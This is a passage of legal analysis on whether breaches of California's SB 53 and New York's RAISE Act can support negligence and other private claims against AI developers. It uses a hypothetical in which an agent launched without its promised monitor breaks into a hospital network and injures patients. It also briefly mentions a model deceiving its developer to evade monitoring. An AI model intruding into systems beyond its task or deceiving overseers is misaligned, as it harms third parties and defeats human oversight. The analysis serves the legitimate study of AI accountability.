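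California and New York both elect their attorneys general, so politics can also affect which cases they bring. An attorney general might decline to sue a large local employer, or sue an unpopular company shortly before an election. Victims cannot overrule these decisions, and even if the state wins, they are not compensated for costs such as medical bills.

Some of SB 1047's opponents worried instead that officials would have too much power. Anthropic warned that a new division with a broad and vague mandate might follow its own opinions or "political agenda" and hurt startups as well as large developers. SB 53 largely addresses this concern, because legislators removed the attorney general's power to redefine which companies the law covers, and developers are judged mainly against promises they wrote themselves. The attorney general can still choose whom to sue, and OpenAI has already complained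 of being singled out, although in a case brought under older laws.

These two complaints are compatible, because an office that brings few cases can still frighten a company if nobody can predict which cases it will bring. Private suits would make up only for too little enforcement, since they would not restrain an attorney general who does too much.

### The argument reopens

Pho reported that Wiener criticized the veto after the Hugging Face break-in, but the veto only partly explains why the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The July 2025 version of the bill counted a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it damaged property, even if nobody was hurt, so Hugging Face's losses might well have qualified. It also counted cases where a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, without requiring proof that the risk of catastrophe had increased. Legislators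 narrowed both definitions in September, in the same round of changes that cut the penalty.

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. A lower reporting threshold or a larger penalty would strengthen enforcement by the attorney general, but Hugging Face would still have no claim under the Act.

A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would go further by treating AI systems as products and creating a federal claim against developers for harm from defective ones. Injured people and state attorneys general could both bring that claim. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025, and it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

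## Whether the duties can set the standard in a negligence case

How much a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act can help an injured person prove negligence depends partly on which duty the developer broke and on whether legislators or the developer decided what that duty required.

### A hospital loses its network

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its published framework never to release an agent without a monitor, a program that stops the agent if it tries to enter a computer system without permission. The monitor for a new model is behind schedule, and managers decide to launch without it. A customer asks the model to repair a slow database. While doing so, the model gets into a hospital's network and disables it for six hours. Three patients are injured because staff cannot open their charts. The patients lose $2 million and the hospital loses $4 million.

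California's attorney general would have a strong claim under SB 53. The state would have to prove that the company promised a monitor and launched without it, but not that the monitor would have worked. The penalty could reach $1 million. The company would probably also have to report the incident, because a loss of control that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident even if it hurts only one person.

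The patients would have to prove both carelessness and causation.

### California's presumption of negligence

Negligence per se would help them with the first of these. The California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669* (1967) tells courts to presume that a defendant failed to use due care if four conditions hold:

1. The defendant broke a law, which can be a statute, a local ordinance or a regulation.
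2. That breach was the proximate cause of someone's death or injury, or of damage to property, meaning that the link was close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.
3. The injury came from the kind of occurrence the rule was designed to prevent.
4. The injured person belonged to the class of people the rule was meant to protect.

Under the case law cited in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), a standard jury instruction with notes for judges, the jury decides whether the first two conditions are met and the judge decides the last two. According to the notes, the presumption applies only within a negligence claim.

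A broken framework promise seems to meet the first condition easily, because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework, so breaking the promise also violates the statute. But a judge still has to accept the statute as the standard of care. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a case the Judicial Council quotes, the California Supreme Court described legislatures as having "generalized a standard from the experience of the community". Here the developer, not California's legislature, decided that agents need monitors, and a competitor that had promised no monitor could have launched the same model without breaching its framework. A judge may not want each company's promises to become its own legal standard of care. This is probably the most serious objection to using SB 53 for negligence per se.

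To prove causation, the patients would need an expert to study the model's activity logs and testify that the monitor would have caught the intrusion. Under a 2016 appeals court decision in the same notes, once a plaintiff shows a violation and a substantial probability that it caused the injury, the defendant has to prove that the violation did not cause it. That would help the patients a good deal, because the developer has the logs and knows how the monitor performs.

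Most of SB 53's other duties would give the patients little help. A late report about the hospital incident could not have caused the incident. If the company had hidden a similar intrusion a month earlier, the patients could argue that a prompt report would have led the state to warn hospitals. But California's Office of Emergency Services may choose whether to pass reports on to other agencies, and the public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. The patients would have to prove that a warning would have gone out, reached this hospital and changed what it did.

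The third condition raises a dispute about scale. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and three injuries is far below its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The developer would argue that the legislature was not trying to prevent accidents this small. The patients could reply that section 669 concerns the nature of the occurrence, not its size, and that SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the incidents it covers. In the earlier boiler example, the neighbour with a broken leg could rely on the inspection rule even if legislators had been worried about an explosion that would flatten the street.

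The patients seem to have the better argument, at least about a monitor meant to stop cyberattacks. Their argument would be much weaker if the developer had instead skipped a promised test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, since that test has nothing to do with hospital networks.

The fourth condition is less of a problem. SB 53's findings, the statements of purpose at the start of the Act, mention protecting the public, and hospital patients are members of the public. But the developer could argue that a law protecting everyone does not protect any particular class.

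Even if the patients meet all four conditions, the developer can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a person of ordinary prudence who wanted to obey the law would have done. A developer that installed the monitor but missed a hidden fault might succeed, while one whose managers knowingly launched without the monitor almost certainly would not.

### New York's rule for state statutes

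In New York, a statutory violation can have an even stronger effect. Writing for the state's highest court in *Yenem Corp. v 281 Broadway Holdings*, Judge Ciparick (2012) restated the usual rule. Violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence per se, and some statutes create absolute liability, which applies no matter how careful the defendant was. Violating a city ordinance is only evidence of negligence.

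In *Yenem*, a developer's excavation in Manhattan left the building next door leaning by about nine inches and forced a pizzeria inside to close. The rule protecting neighbouring buildings was in the city's code, but it had begun as a state law in 1855 and had barely changed since. The court therefore treated it like a state statute and held the defendants liable.

The New York State Unified Court System's reason for the distinction might weaken the three patients' case. It says that treating the violation of an ordinance or agency rule as negligence per se would substantially change the state's common law, the law judges make through their decisions, and that only the Legislature should do that. A company's safety team has less authority to change the common law than a city council has. The patients could answer that the Legislature itself ordered developers to comply with their frameworks,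 and that a promise to install a particular monitor is about as specific as a duty can be.

The developer would also point to the clause in the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) under which nothing in the RAISE Act creates a private right of action. New York courts sometimes find an implied right to sue under a statute that does not mention one. They use a test from *Sheehy v. Big Flats Community Day* (1989), which asks three things:

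- whether the plaintiff belongs to the class the statute was enacted to benefit;
- whether a private right would promote the statute's purpose;
- whether it would fit the legislative scheme.

A plaintiff must satisfy all three, and the last matters most. In *Ortiz v Ciox Health LLC*, Judge Singas (2021) applied the test to the claim of a patient whose hospital's contractor had charged her $1.50 a page for medical records when the law capped the price at 75 cents. The patient lost, mainly because public officials could already enforce the cap and she could use another court procedure if the price kept her from getting her records.

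The RAISE Act's clause makes the *Sheehy* test unnecessary, since the Legislature has answered the question. But the developer could use similar reasoning against negligence per se, arguing that the patients are trying to enforce the Act through a negligence claim. The patients would reply that, unlike the attorney general, they have to prove harm and causation.

Another clause in the same section supports the patients, because it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible for an injury. A penalty does not depend on injury, so the clause would be most useful in lawsuits by victims. The drafters therefore seem to have expected such lawsuits to continue.

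### A broken promise as evidence

If a court refuses to apply negligence per se, the patients can still use the framework as evidence. It would be good evidence because the developer had foreseen that an agent might break into other systems, identified a precaution and thought it practical enough to promise. Internal messages might also show why the managers launched anyway.

SB 53 makes this kind of evidence easier to get. Because every large developer must publish a framework, the patients could check whether competitors use similar monitors. The Act's findings describe writing, using and publishing frameworks as "an industry best practice". If a company redacts a published document, it must keep the removed information for five years, so the patients' lawyers could ask a court to order the company to disclose it.

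Industry practice can affect negligence liability even without a statute. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, and two co-authors warned in a 2024 report for the research organization RAND that developers who do not use industry-leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability. If most competitors had installed monitors, the three patients could argue that this developer was negligent for not having one, whether or not it had promised to install one.

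The jury would still have to decide whether launching without the monitor was unreasonable. One common approach is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose waiting for the monitor would have cost the developer $100,000 and reduced the chance of this $6 million accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is 2 percent of $6 million, or $120,000, so the developer should have waited. If the monitor would have reduced the chance only to 2 percent, the expected saving is $60,000, and launching looks easier to justify even though the developer broke the same promise. A full calculation would also include any larger accidents the monitor might have prevented, which could easily change the answer.

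The difference between breaking a promise and being careless is especially important in New York. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), the state's highest court held that breaking an internal company rule is not negligence by itself. If the rule demands more than reasonable care, breaking it is not even evidence of negligence. The developer would argue that its framework demanded more than reasonable care. The patients would respond that *Gilson* involved an ordinary internal rule, not one that a state statute requires the company to follow.

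The concern behind that rule also applies to AI frameworks. The threat of penalties already gives developers a reason to make vague promises, and courts would strengthen that reason if they turned every precise promise into a legal standard. The RAISE Act's requirement to describe safety practices in detail should limit vagueness, but a developer can still describe a weak practice in detail.

Ordinary negligence gives a company less reason to keep its framework vague, because a jury can compare the company's conduct with that of its competitors. A court that treats frameworks as evidence rather than as binding standards might therefore lead developers to make more useful promises, but injured people would have more to prove.

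A developer that kept all its promises could still lose a negligence case, because under the case law the Judicial Council quotes, complying with the law does not prove the absence of negligence. That seems particularly fair under SB 53, since a company could otherwise protect itself from lawsuits by making only minimal promises and keeping them.

### What a duty of reasonable care would have added

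SB 1047 would have stated the standard directly by requiring developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harm. The final text listed considerations for judging whether a developer had done so, including the quality of its safety and security protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

This broader duty would have added little through negligence per se. An injured person would have had to prove that the developer was careless to show that it had violated a duty of reasonable care, and the presumption is supposed to spare her from proving that. The ban in New York's June 2025 text on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm had the same problem. A New York court might also have found "unreasonable risk" too general to be a specific duty.

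The duty could still have helped in other ways. A developer may argue that it owes no duty of care to strangers harmed through a customer's use of its model. SB 1047 would have made that argument harder for disasters within its scope and given courts a list of facts to consider. It would have helped the hospital patients only indirectly, because three injuries and $6 million in losses fall far short of critical harm under either bill.

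In his August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed among the bill's main benefits that it would deter harm by clarifying the standard of care. Wiener defended the bill by pointing out that people could already sue AI developers under existing injury law. Both could be right, since developers can have a legal duty even when it is unclear exactly what that duty requires.

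Still, the industry had some reason to fear new liability, because a clearer standard makes some lawsuits easier to win even if it creates no new claim. But the standard would also have helped a careful developer, which could have shown a jury that it had a good protocol and followed it. Calvin also points out that, under the August amendments, the original developer would not have been responsible for the harm if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

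SB 53 contains no general duty of reasonable care. The closest it comes is finding (p), that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". The March 2026 version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes the same finding almost word for word.

An injured person's lawyer would quote finding (p) because it uses the negligence terms "due care" and "foreseeable". The developer's lawyer would quote Wiener's remark that SB 53 was not a liability bill and the first half of the finding's sentence, which states the Legislature's intent to create more transparency. The developer probably has the better reading on whether the finding creates a duty, since a finding doesn't require anyone to do anything. The injured person could use the finding more modestly, to show that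 legislators considered these risks foreseeable and expected developers to take precautions beyond disclosure.

### Private claims under the Unfair Competition Law

Private plaintiffs can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law if they lost money or property because of the business practice they challenge. They can seek an injunction or restitution, which mostly means the return of money or property the defendant took from them, but they cannot recover damages, including compensation for injuries. The three patients therefore could not use the law to recover the $2 million, although a customer misled into buying the model might get a refund.

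A private plaintiff might still be able to use a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, but an injunction is a different remedy. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a federal banking statute even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it. The court relied partly on a clause preserving state law. A developer would argue that SB 53 is different because its drafters meant to leave all enforcement to the attorney general.

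Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that four groups led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund are seeking an injunction to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups will probably have to show that they lost money or property themselves, for instance by diverting staff time to deal with the companies' conduct. A narrower request, such as an order to install a promised monitor, would be easier for a judge to grant and supervise.

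The complaint could help injured people even if the groups lose. It collects the companies' own warnings, including a statement in an Anthropic securities filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that has published such warnings will have trouble telling a jury that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

### No test case yet

As of early December 2026, no negligence complaint or ruling that relies on SB 53 seems to be publicly known, though a complaint could cite the Act without attracting attention. People are already suing AI developers for negligence without relying on the Act. *OpenAI Sued Again Over ChatGPT's Role In Murder-Suicide* (Kang, 2026) describes a claim that the chatbot's negligent design led a man to kill his mother and himself. That suit was reported days after SB 53's duties began, so the Act is very unlikely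 to have governed the events behind it.

A good test case would involve a precise promise, a deliberate breach and an injury that the promised safeguard would probably have prevented. The hospital case has all three. If the developer had installed the monitor and an intrusion had still got past it, the patients might have no negligence claim, because reasonable care does not guarantee safety. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, raises this problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. If reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that AI agents pose to outsiders, negligence may be the wrong framework for the harm they cause. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 for strict liability in some AI cases, under which a developer would pay for the harm even if it had been careful.
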